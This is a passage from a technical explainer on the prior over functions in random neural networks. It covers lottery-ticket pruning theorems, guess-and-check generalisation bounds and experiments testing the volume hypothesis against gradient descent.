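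Mean-field scaling gives each Boolean function the same prior fraction as standard scaling does, but the hidden units' average contribution must be much larger to produce an output of a given size. Suppose there are 10,000 units, each with a contribution whose standard deviation is 1. Under standard scaling, the contributions must average 0.01 to produce an output of 1, so a typical unit can look the same as it did before conditioning on the output. Under mean-field scaling they must average 1, a full standard deviation. Conditioning on the output therefore changes the hidden layers substantially, and they can take on a structure that depends on the task. Mingard notes that such limits have no closed-form description in terms of fixed correlations, because the hidden layers change during training.

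### Depth can make the output constant

Adding layers changes the correlations between inputs. In an infinitely wide network of ReLU units without biases, each layer turns a correlation c into (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c))/π, which is greater than c unless c is already 1. For the inputs 10 and 01, which start with a correlation of 0, the probabilities change as follows.

| Hidden layers | Correlation | 00 and 11, each | 01 and 10, each |
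|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 35% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 42% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 49% | 1% |

In the same infinite-width setting, Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that each added ReLU layer makes the outputs less balanced on average, for any set of inputs that aren't already perfectly correlated. Their samples for seven-bit functions, with hidden layers of 64 units, showed the same trend. As the number of layers grows, "always 0" and "always 1" each approach a probability of one half, so every other function becomes rare, including simple ones such as AND.

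*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) describes another way that narrow ReLU networks can collapse. Without biases, each unit receives a random weighted sum that is negative with probability one half, in which case the unit outputs 0. A layer of w units outputs only zeros with probability 2^−w, and every later layer then does the same. The probability that an input still has any effect after L layers is therefore (1 − 2^−w)^L, which is 0.16% for 100 layers of four units each. With 40 units per layer, this kind of collapse takes around a trillion layers, so the rising correlations matter at much smaller depths. Berchenko concludes more generally that wide, shallow networks and deep, narrow ones are biased towards simple functions for different reasons.

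Berchenko also proves a version for other activations that output 0 at 0, such as tanh. If the standard deviation of the weights is below 1/√w divided by the activation's slope at zero, small signals shrink towards zero from layer to layer. The network can still compute a non-constant Boolean function, because the sign of a shrinking output can depend on the input. For small signals, tanh is almost linear, and Mingard and colleagues showed in 2019 that in a linear network without biases, depth doesn't affect the distribution of the number of ones. "Always 0" then keeps its probability of 1/128 for seven bits. Random biases change this because they push all inputs in the same direction at each layer while the differences between the inputs fade.

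Collapse is avoidable in practice. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's values across a group of examples, makes ReLU networks less likely to compute a constant function.

### Depth can also make the output chaotic

Large weights have the opposite effect in tanh networks. Most units then output values close to −1 or 1, and a small difference between two inputs switches some of them from one extreme to the other. These switches cause more switches in the next layer. In the limit of very large weights, each unit outputs the sign of its total input, and without biases a layer turns a correlation of c between two inputs into (2/π) × arcsin(c). Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.71 after one layer and 0.14 after five. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and they call the regime in which inputs become more alike the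 ordered regime.

ReLU networks without biases don't have this transition. Multiplying all their weights by eight makes the output larger but never changes its sign.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, used the transition to vary the strength of the simplicity bias. They drew 10^8 weight settings for tanh networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and increased the spread of the weights from 1 to 8, where a spread of 1 means each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√w. At a spread of 1, the prior resembled that of ReLU networks, and every level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. Complex functions are exponentially more numerous than simple ones, but each is exponentially less probable, and the two effects roughly cancel.

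At a spread of 8, a random network was far more likely to compute a complex function. Some simplicity bias remained, since the estimated probability of each of the simplest functions was about 10^25 times the average over all functions. But that average is only 3 × 10^−39, so each of them had a probability of around 3 × 10^−14, compared with about 1% for the top function under Zipf's law. Chaos therefore enormously reduces the prior fraction for a simple target.

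Chaos makes a complex target more probable, but by a much smaller factor than it makes a simple target less probable. Under Zipf's law for functions of seven input bits, the function in the middle of the ranking has about 1/44 of the average probability. If all functions became equally probable, its prior fraction would rise 44-fold, while that of the most common function would fall by a factor of about 4 × 10^36.

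Mingard shows that in the limit of infinite depth, all pairs of different inputs have the same output correlation. A function's prior fraction then depends only on how many ones it outputs. If the correlation is one half, every number of ones is equally probable. A three-bit function can output from 0 to 8 ones, so each constant function has a probability of 1/9. Each of the 70 balanced functions has a probability of 1/630, whether it is parity or a copy of the first input. Unbalanced functions are still more probable than balanced ones, but among the balanced functions, simple ones are no more probable than complex ones. Since Zipf's law can hold approximately even in this case, finding it in a network's prior doesn't show that the prior favours useful functions.

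The simplicity bias therefore depends partly on how the network is designed. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the activation function changed the strength of the bias, and describes an automated search for activation functions that help a network do well on new data.

### What happens with more inputs

Once a network can express every function of its inputs, more width or depth adds no new functions, but each added input bit squares the number of possible functions. For the threshold unit without a bias, the probability of "always 0" halves with each added input. Parity becomes rare much faster in the OR-of-ANDs network. With just enough hidden units to compute parity, parity's prior fraction is 4.5 × 10^−5 for three bits, 2.2 × 10^−11 for four and 1.4 × 10^−25 for five. If all functions were equally probable, it would be 3.9 × 10^−3, 1.5 ×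 10^−5 and 2.3 × 10^−10. Part of the fall in parity's prior fraction comes from the added hidden units, because each extra bit doubles the number of ANDs parity needs.

For most functions, sampling can't show such changes. If Zipf's law holds across all seven-bit functions, only about 10^8 of them have a probability above 10^−10, and together they account for about a fifth of the total probability. Even with ten billion draws, we can't measure the probabilities of the functions that make up the other four-fifths. The sample usually contains no examples of a specific complex function at any width, so we can't tell from it whether widening the network made that function more or less probable.

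When the input space is too large to record every output, researchers record outputs on only a few inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1,000 images for a network with four layers and again found that the more probable sets of labels were simpler. In Mingard's tests of Zipf's law, 10^8 draws covered most of the roughly one million ways to label 20 images, but only a tiny share of the 10^30 ways to label 100. These prior fractions apply only to labels on the chosen images. Two networks that agree on all 100 images can still compute different functions, and even a complete table of outputs isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produced them.

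## Containing a correct circuit and computing with it

A random network that gives wrong outputs may still contain a correct circuit, which is a set of connections that would compute the right function if the others were removed. Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, which leaves a subnetwork. Each weight can be kept or set to zero, so a network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks. Going from 21 weights to 201, as in the earlier example, multiplies the number of weights by about ten and the number of subnetworks by about 10^54.

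Adding random units to a network cannot reduce containment in this sense. Pruning all the new units gives back the old network, so every circuit it contained is still available. The prior fraction may fall, however, because the new units normally stay connected to the output.

The number of subnetworks doesn't tell us how fast containment rises, since they overlap heavily and aren't independent chances. That takes a theorem.

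### From lottery tickets to a theorem

The winning tickets that Frankle and Carbin described in 2018 still needed training. Soon afterwards, several groups found subnetworks of random networks that performed well without training. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) mention that a large image classifier with random weights, a Wide ResNet-50, contains a subnetwork as accurate as a fully trained ResNet-34, a smaller classifier.

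Malach and colleagues published the first proof in 2020. Let the target be a network with l layers of d units each, and let ε be the largest error allowed. Their random network needed 2l layers and a width of about d^5 × l²/ε². Pensia and colleagues kept the 2l layers but reduced the width to

C × d × log(d² × l / min(ε, δ)),

where C is a constant and δ is the probability of failure. For three layers of 100 units, with ε and δ both at 1%, the first formula gives 9 × 10^14 units per layer. The second gives about 1,500, before multiplying by C.

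The theorem covers random ReLU networks with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, inputs of length at most 1, and targets whose layers never lengthen their input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the same random network contains, for every such target, a subnetwork whose outputs are within ε of the target's on all these inputs. The targets include small networks for parity, once we scale down their weights and supply a constant input in place of the biases. The probability that a random network contains a parity circuit therefore approaches 1 as the network widens.

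### Building one weight from many

The improvement comes from the subset sum problem, which asks for numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random weights are 0.83, −0.41, 0.57 and −0.12. The closest single weight, 0.57, is off by 0.27, but 0.83 − 0.41 − 0.12 is exactly 0.30. A random number between −1 and 1 lands within ε of the target with probability ε, so finding a single match takes about 1/ε tries. But each additional number doubles the number of subsets. George Lueker proved in 1998 that, with high probability, a constant multiple of log(1/ε) random numbers is enough for every total between −0.5 and 0.5 to have a subset whose sum is within ε of it.

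Pensia and colleagues use this to replace each connection in the target.

1. Take a connection that multiplies its input x by w, where w is positive. Put a block of random ReLU units in its place. Unit i multiplies x by a random weight a, and its connection to the output has a random weight b.
2. When x is positive, the units with a positive a each contribute a × b × x, and the others output 0. Prune these units' outgoing connections so that the remaining products a × b add up to about w.
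3. Do the same for negative x, using the units with a negative a.
4. Use the same block for every connection that starts from the same input. Each of these connections leads to a different unit in the next layer, so the block can have separate outgoing connections for each.

A target layer with d inputs therefore needs d blocks, although it has d² weights. The extra layer of blocks doubles the depth. The d² × l in the formula is roughly the number of weights in the target, all of which have to succeed at once.

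Pensia and colleagues tried this on a network with 500 hidden units that classified handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. They replaced each of its 397,000 weights with the sum of a subset of about 21 random numbers, and the accuracy stayed the same. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

Computers store weights with limited precision, which makes exact copies possible. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, studied weights drawn from evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. They proved that a random network contains an exact copy of every target of a given size if its width is about d times the logarithm of the number of possible values. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the blocks get larger. They solved the subset sums for a network with 25 million weights in about 33 minutes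 on one processor.

In the earlier example of a string divided into blocks, a mechanism of c bits needed around 2^c blocks because all c bits had to turn up in the same block. Pruning can combine parts from different places, so the number of random weights only has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of bits that describe the target.

### The choice carries the information

The main objection to inferring much from containment is that whoever does the pruning supplies the circuit. For example, if we can delete whichever flips we like, a sequence of 200 coin flips has about a 99.8% chance of containing any given message of 80 binary digits, but the message comes from our deletions rather than from the coin.

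A lower bound from Pensia and colleagues makes this precise for networks. A random network with N weights has at most 2^N pruned versions, and these must include a match within error ε for each target. Even when the targets are only linear maps with d inputs and d outputs, there are so many distinguishable ones that N must be at least about d² × log(1/ε). The list of weights to keep is therefore at least about as long as a description of the target.

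The single weight of 0.30 can illustrate the difference between containing a correct circuit and computing with it. Suppose a network's output weight is the sum of n random numbers between −1 and 1, and we count the sum as correct if it is within 0.01 of 0.30.

| Random numbers | Subsets | Correct subsets, on average | Share of subsets that are correct | Probability that the full sum is correct |
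|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.77% | 0.59% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.2 | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 4,500 | 0.43% | 0.30% |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3.4 × 10^9 | 0.31% | 0.22% |

As n grows, the number of correct subsets increases rapidly, but the unpruned sum becomes less likely to be correct. If we divide the sum by √n, as standard scaling does, that probability levels off at about 1.2% instead. Pruning at random doesn't help either. With twenty numbers per weight, a random subset has a 0.43% chance of getting a given weight right, so the probability of getting all 397,000 weights of the digit classifier right is about 10^−940,000.

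In both experiments the researchers already knew which weights they wanted, so the solver only had to copy them. Kumar and colleagues call the target network "merely a proof artifact" that nobody knows in practice. Finding a good subnetwork without it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Letting training choose

In practice, though, engineers use training data to guide pruning, and the data can supply the information that the random weights lack. Pensia and colleagues also pruned random networks with edge-popup, an algorithm that uses training data to choose which connections to keep and leaves the weights unchanged. Its results depended on the architecture, even among networks with about the same number of weights, which should contain similarly good subnetworks. How easily training finds a circuit therefore depends on more than whether the network contains one.

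*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* works out a case in which width helps training to choose. The target is the parity of k of the n input bits, and training has to discover which k. Each hidden unit starts with s randomly chosen input weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0. A unit is "good" if all k relevant inputs are among its s active ones. The share of all possible choices of s inputs that include the k relevant ones is

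s(s − 1)…(s − k + 1) / [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)].

If s is greater than 4k, each of the k factors is more than half of s/n, so the probability that a unit is good is at least (s/2n)^k. The expected number of good units is the width times this probability, so a width of (2n/s)^k is enough to expect at least one.

With 105 input bits, four of them relevant, and 21 active weights per unit, the bound gives a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 that a unit is good, which implies a width of 10,000. The exact probability is about 1 in 799, so 799 units contain one good unit on average. A layer that wide still has a 37% chance of containing no good unit, and about 3,700 units are needed to be 99% sure of at least one. Doubling the inputs to 210 while keeping 21 active weights raises the number of units needed for one good unit on average about 16-fold, to roughly 13,000. If each unit instead starts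 with a fifth of its inputs active, that number approaches 625 as the number of inputs grows.

Before training, a good unit adds up 21 bits, 17 of which are irrelevant, and applies a ReLU, so it doesn't yet compute parity. Its advantage appears in the first step of training, when the training signal, averaged over all inputs, is stronger on its relevant weights than on its irrelevant ones. A unit that lacks one relevant input gets a signal only for that input, and a unit that lacks two or more gets none.

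Fewer active weights make good units rarer but easier to train. The number of examples needed to detect the signal scales as s^(k−1) instead of n^(k−1), or about 9,000 instead of 1.2 million for the numbers above. For even k, the paper proves that gradient descent learns the parity with at least 99% probability, given enough examples and a width proportional to (n/s)^k. The paper also reports about 200,000 training runs on parities, with widths from 10 to 100,000. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. The pattern was similar with ordinary dense starting weights.

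This is a good reply to the objection, but the search still takes resources. There are about 4.8 million ways to pick four bits out of 105. The paper proves that if the network is too small, the training too short and the data too limited relative to the number of possible parities, the course of training might not depend on the target. Training can also select a wrong circuit. The pruning theorem covers every small target at once, so a wide random network contains the wrong circuits as well as the right one.

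### A solution near every random network

We can also change all the weights slightly instead of removing connections. *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random Network* (Amari, 2020) gives an elementary proof that the change needed to reach any target function shrinks towards zero as the network widens.

In the simplest version, the hidden layer stays fixed and only the p weights into the output change. Each weight has a typical size of 1/√p, so the weight vector has length about 1. Suppose the output for one example has to rise by 1, and every hidden unit outputs 1 for this example. Adding 1/p to each weight is enough, and this moves the weight vector a distance of √(p × 1/p²) = 1/√p. With 10,000 hidden units, weights of about 0.01 change by 0.0001 each, and the total distance is 0.01. With n examples, there are n such conditions on the p weights, and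 the proof works as long as n is below roughly √p.

"Any target function" therefore means any list of outputs on the n training examples. The theorem doesn't constrain the outputs on other inputs. Ten-bit parity has 1,024 possible inputs, so covering them all would take more than about a million hidden units. Twenty-bit parity would take about a trillion. Wrong lists of outputs are also as close as the right one, up to a constant factor. As in the infinite-width limit, the hidden layer stays almost exactly as it was drawn from the prior.

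A target can also be close and still be almost impossible to hit by chance. In the example with 10,000 units, a random step of length 0.01 typically changes the output by only 0.01, because the effects of changing different weights mostly cancel. If the changes are Gaussian, the probability that the output rises by 1 or more is about 10^−2,174. With a million units, the target is ten times closer, but the probability that a random step of that length reaches it is about 10^−217,000. Gradient descent reaches the target because it moves all the weights in the right direction at once.

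### Random steps from a trained model

Random steps do much better when they start from the weights of a trained language model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of a model and measured the solution density, which is how often the noise improved the model's score on a task by a given margin. In the Qwen2.5 family of language models, solution density rose steadily with size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Gan and Isola also built a guess-and-check method that tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the best 50 or so, and takes a majority vote among the resulting models' answers.

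These measurements start from trained models, so they don't estimate a prior fraction. When Gan and Isola applied the same method to models without pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), accuracy stayed near zero at every size. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) likewise reports that pretraining by random perturbation needs many perturbations per step, although other researchers had fine-tuned pretrained models with about a hundred.

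Solution density also counts improvements on a benchmark, which can occur without a better mechanism. Gan and Isola examined this for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their method reached 86.7% accuracy, of which 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

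Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any weights. A language model scores every possible next word or word fragment. They added a fixed random number to each score, then selected and voted as before. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of random weight changes raised it to 74.7%. The gains therefore don't require better circuits nearby, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule out such circuits, and the largest language model they tested had 7 billion weights.

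Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest why such small changes are enough. They trained a constant vector for each layer and added it to the layer's output for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about as much as a standard fine-tuning method that trains far more parameters. They conclude that the models already had the ability and the vectors only activated it. If so, a higher density around larger models may mostly reflect how much those models learned in pretraining.

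The density can also be high because the starting point is poor. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on small Sudoku puzzles and tracked the share of random changes that improved it. The share was sizeable at first and fell to zero partway through training. A small image network that started from random weights showed the same pattern, so even an untrained network can have many slightly better neighbours.

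Both models kept improving after the share reached zero. At each step, the method averages the random changes, giving positive weight to those that scored above the group's average and negative weight to those below it. The useless parts of the changes mostly cancel, leaving the useful direction they have in common. Training can therefore reach a better network even when every candidate it tries is worse than the current one.

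## The share of correct networks among those that fit the training data

Once there are training examples, correct weight settings only have to be common compared with the other settings that fit those examples. Correct settings can therefore make up a large fraction of those that fit, even when they are a tiny fraction of all settings.

The and/or trees give an exact example. Suppose a large random formula of two variables has to output 0 for the input 00 and 1 for both 01 and 10. Only OR and XOR do this, and they differ on the input 11. OR makes up 3.8% of large formulas and XOR 0.23%, so the conditional fraction of XOR is 0.23/(3.8 + 0.23), or about 5.7%, which is 25 times its prior fraction. The conditional fraction would be the same if both functions were a million times rarer.

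Formula size matters only if it changes this ratio. With one variable and the single example "x = 1 gives 1", the functions that fit are x and True. Together they make up half of all formulas at every size, so x's share of the formulas that fit is twice its share of all formulas. Its share of those that fit is 50% with one gate and 46% with four, and approaches 42% as the formula grows. A second example, "x = 0 gives 0", rules out True and raises this share to 100% at every size.

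With more input bits, far more incorrect functions fit the examples. For ten input bits and 100 different examples, 2^924 functions fit the data, and nearly all of them agree with the target on only about half of the remaining 924 inputs. If all functions were equally probable, a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than a coin flip on new inputs.

### Guessing formulas until one fits

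Berchenko proved that guess and check avoids this problem when it draws large and/or trees instead of functions. The proof, slightly simplified below, needs only the lower bound on the target function's share of large trees. For n variables and a target whose smallest formula has L leaves, this bound is 1/(8n)^(L+1).

1. Imagine drawing the whole sequence of random formulas before seeing any examples. The expected number of guesses until one computes the target is at most (8n)^(L+1).
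2. The target fits every example, so guess and check stops at that guess or earlier.
3. Call a function poor if it agrees with the target on at most 90% of all inputs. A poor function gets one random example right with probability at most 0.9, so it passes s independent examples with probability at most 0.9^s.
4. Guess and check returns a poor function only if one of the guesses up to the first correct one is poor and passes. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The risk is therefore at most (8n)^(L+1) × 0.9^s.

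The number of guesses grows exponentially with the complexity of the target, but the chance that a poor function fits every example shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If the target is the XOR of two variables out of a hundred, L is 4 and the expected number of guesses could be as high as 3 × 10^14. Yet 361 examples, out of about 10^30 possible inputs, are enough to bring the risk of a poor result below 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the random formulas, so once they are large, making them a thousand times larger doesn't increase the number of examples needed.

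Berchenko states the theorem for any fixed level of agreement above one half. For a level of ½ + ε, the risk goes to zero as n grows, provided the target's complexity is at most b × s/log n, where b is any constant below −log(½ + ε). This version measures complexity in gates and uses the misprinted form of the tree bound, so its exponent is too low by two, an error that matters only for very simple targets.

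According to the paper, guess and check on black-and-white images of 784 pixels avoids overfitting with a million examples if the target needs no more than about 350,000 gates. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It comes from dividing a million by the base-10 logarithm of 784. Using the natural logarithm gives 150,000, and both calculations omit the constant b. If we require 90% agreement and use the bound above, the limit is about 12,000 leaves.

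The guarantee applies even to parity. The smallest known formula for sixteen-bit parity has 256 leaves, and about 11,900 examples out of 65,536 possible inputs are enough for a 99% chance of at least 90% agreement with the parity function. The bound on the number of guesses is above 10^541, so nobody could run the procedure.

A formula can agree with parity on 90% of inputs without computing parity, though. Some functions differ from parity on a single input, and only a training example with that input can rule them out. The theorem limits the share of poor functions among those that fit, but the share that is exactly correct can be much smaller than the share that is approximately correct.

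### The same argument for networks

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, used nearly the same proof for neural networks. If a random network computes the target with probability p, then

N = (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough for guess and check to return a network with an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. What remains is to find a lower bound for p.

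Under the counting argument's assumptions, each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability, and a narrow network (the "teacher") computes the target. A wider network with the same number of layers can copy the teacher by giving some of its units the teacher's weights and silencing the spare ones. With one hidden layer, only a spare unit's weight into the output has to be zero to silence it, and its other weights can have any values.

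For the parity of twenty bits, the counting method needs twenty hidden units and 23 different weight values, so we set Q to 32. For an error rate of 10% and a 99% chance of success, the bound gives the following numbers.

| Hidden units | Weights | Weights that need particular values | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 441 | 441 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 2,201 | 521 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 22,001 | 1,421 | 49,000 |
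| 10,000 | 220,001 | 10,421 | 361,000 |

There are about a million possible inputs. A network with 1,000 hidden units has fifty times as many weights as the smallest one in the table, but the guarantee needs only about three times as many examples.

In deeper networks, a spare unit must not influence any of the teacher's units in the next layer, which requires one zero weight for each of them. Buzaglo and colleagues show that fewer parameters need to be zero if every unit also has its own scale factor, as in networks with batch normalisation. Setting the scale factor and the bias to zero then removes a unit's influence completely, however wide the next layer is.

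The guarantee weakens with width, but this doesn't show that wide networks generalise worse, because the calculation counts only copies of the teacher whose spare units are silent. It leaves out networks whose spare units cancel each other or help compute the target in another way. When the weights have mean zero, the Gaussian limit implies that the prior fraction of networks computing a given Boolean function usually levels off as width grows. The number of examples needed for guess and check would then level off too, though perhaps at a very high value for parity.

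It is unknown whether realistic tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match the 25% error rate of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset if the teacher had 5% of ResNet-50's width, or about 159,000 weights. They point out that standard training might fail to find such a network even if one exists.

### The volume hypothesis and its first tests

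The volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy most of the volume. If so, guess and check, which draws weights at random until they fit the data, should do about as well as gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss landscape is all you need* after testing guess and check on pairs of image categories from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their networks had more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and had to fit between 2 and 32 images. Such a network can fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

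The sampled networks did about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Wider sampled networks also did better than narrower ones. But the comparison with SGD was between networks that had a similar loss after each layer's weights were rescaled. Chiang and colleagues noted that SGD would do much better in a comparison of all networks that fit the data, because guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

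Peleg and Hein (2024) found a flaw in the comparison between SGD and guess and check in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Starting weights between −1 and 1 make a network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops. With sixteen images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from these starting weights, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check didn't change, because rescaling the layers of the ReLU networks doesn't alter their classifications.

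They also repeated the width test with three architectures. As the networks widened, SGD improved, but the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, as did the probability that a random network fits the training images. Extra width therefore made little difference to how well a typical fitting network generalised.

The earlier gain from width depended on how Chiang and colleagues measured the loss. They divided a network's output by the size of its weights, and that ratio is not comparable across widths. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change as the image changes. Among networks with a similar loss on this measure, the wider ones were less accurate.

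Under guess and check, deeper random networks in all three architectures were less likely to fit the data, and those that did fit generalised worse. With SGD, deeper networks generalised worse or about the same. These experiments used at most 32 images, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth hurts when there is more data. Zhang's earlier *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) sampled small networks that separated points on spirals, and found instead that the typical fitting network was more accurate when it had more layers.

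### A case that can be proved

Alexander and colleagues found opposite effects of width and depth in matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The guess-and-check method draws random matrices until their product matches the measurements closely enough.

A two-by-two example shows how width matters. The unknown matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the data include every entry except the 4. The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row). At width one, the model multiplies a column of two numbers by a row of two numbers. Every such product has rank one, so any that matches the three known entries exactly must have 2 × 2/1 = 4 as its last entry.

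At width k, the model adds k of these rank-one matrices and divides by √k. Once k is at least two, the last entry of the sum can take any value. As k grows, the four entries behave like independent normal variables, by the central limit theorem, so the known entries give no information about the unknown one. Guess and check then does no better than a random draw that ignores the data.

The theorem extends this to any fixed number of layers and to some non-linear activation functions. It assumes that the weights are random and independent, with mean zero and standard scaling, and that the test measurements don't overlap with the training measurements. As the width k grows, the probability that guess and check meets any chosen error threshold approaches the probability that a draw from the prior meets it. With Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k, so a hundredfold increase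 in width cuts the bound to a tenth. Gradient descent provably does better in this setting, and the paper describes this as the first known case of such a proof.

The theorem about depth keeps the width fixed and has stricter assumptions. The layers are linear, the weights are Gaussian with a normalised overall scale, and the unknown matrix has rank one. The training measurements must also satisfy restricted isometry, which roughly means that the measurements of a low-rank matrix can't all be small unless the matrix itself is small.

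The proof uses the fact that a long product of random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many random matrices makes the strongest stretch dominate. For two-by-two Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the weaker stretch to the stronger one typically halves with each layer, falling to about 1/1,000 after ten layers and 1/1,000,000 after twenty. If the product and the target both have rank one, their difference has rank at most two. The restricted isometry condition then ensures that a small error on the training measurements implies a small error everywhere. Guess and check therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − O(1/depth), so the bound on the failure rate halves when the depth doubles.

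Depth helps here because it favours rank-one matrices and the target happens to have rank one. In a ReLU network, depth favours constant outputs, which helps much less with telling digits apart.

### Counting fitting networks with more data

Guess and check becomes impossible with more than a few dozen images. If random networks labelled 600 images in ten categories by chance, one in 10^600 would get every label right. Pakman and colleagues therefore used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate the number of networks that fit the data. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or 1.

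The algorithm keeps an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It starts with the same estimate for every combination and walks through the settings.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change if the estimated number of settings for the new combination is no larger than for the old one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
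3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor, which starts at about 2.7.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue until it is very close to 1.

The rule steers the walk away from common combinations, so the walk reaches extremely rare ones as often as the rest. The longest runs took almost four weeks. The final estimates give the number of settings at each test accuracy among those that fit all the training images. That number falls so steeply on both sides of its peak that nearly every network that fits has a test accuracy close to the one at the peak.

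The base network had 64 units in its hidden layer after the image filters, the wider one had 128, and the deeper one had one more layer of filters. The table lists the test accuracies on MNIST, in percent.

| Training images | Network | Random sampling | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 46.2 | 55.2 |
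| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

SGD's advantage over sampling fell from 27 percentage points to 7 for the base network when the number of images increased from 30 to 600. It also shrank for the other networks and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate with more data.

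However, the advantage of SGD grew between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. With 600 MNIST images, gradient descent on all images at once was still 12 to 14 points ahead of sampling. These results don't show that the gap would close completely.

Doubling the width raised the accuracy of random sampling in five of the six combinations of dataset and number of images, by at most 2.4 percentage points. In the sixth, Fashion-MNIST with 300 images, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 62.0%. Adding a layer raised accuracy in three combinations and lowered it in three.

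Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, suggest why the amount of data matters. They use "volume hypothesis" differently, to mean that gradient descent tends to find individual regions of low training loss with a large volume. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the region around each one, using only the loss on a small dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on more data also fitted the small dataset and generalised far better, but their regions were much smaller. When the loss included more data, nearly all the regions shrank, and those around networks that generalised poorly shrank faster. Networks that generalise well can therefore be a small minority when data are scarce and become common as data are added, even if the architecture stays the same. However, the measurements cover only the region around each network, so a large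 number of small regions could change the total volumes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues report stronger support for the volume hypothesis in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; final version 2026). They used simulation methods from molecular physics to sample networks in four tasks, with much more data than guess and check can handle. The typical sampled network generally did as well as or better than networks trained with methods such as SGD. In a test of network width, this advantage shrank as width increased from 30 units and was gone at 1,000.

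Pakman and colleagues present their results as reconciling this finding with the poor performance of guess and check with 32 images. Their trend is in the right direction, but even at 600 images their sampled networks never beat the trained ones. The studies also differ in their tasks, kinds of weights and training methods, so the amount of data may explain only part of the disagreement.

### Why the results on width disagree

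| Source | What was compared | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Sampled networks with similar loss, up to 32 images | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | All sampled networks that fit, up to 32 images | About the same |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation as width goes to infinity | Falls to chance |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary networks, 30 to 600 images, width doubled | Slightly better in five of six cases |
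| Yang and colleagues | Sampled networks against trained ones | Advantage of sampling disappears |

Some of these results measure different things. Selecting networks by loss changes which networks are counted, and the choice of loss measure can reverse the result. Trained networks usually improve with width, so the advantage of sampled networks over them can shrink even if sampled networks don't get worse.

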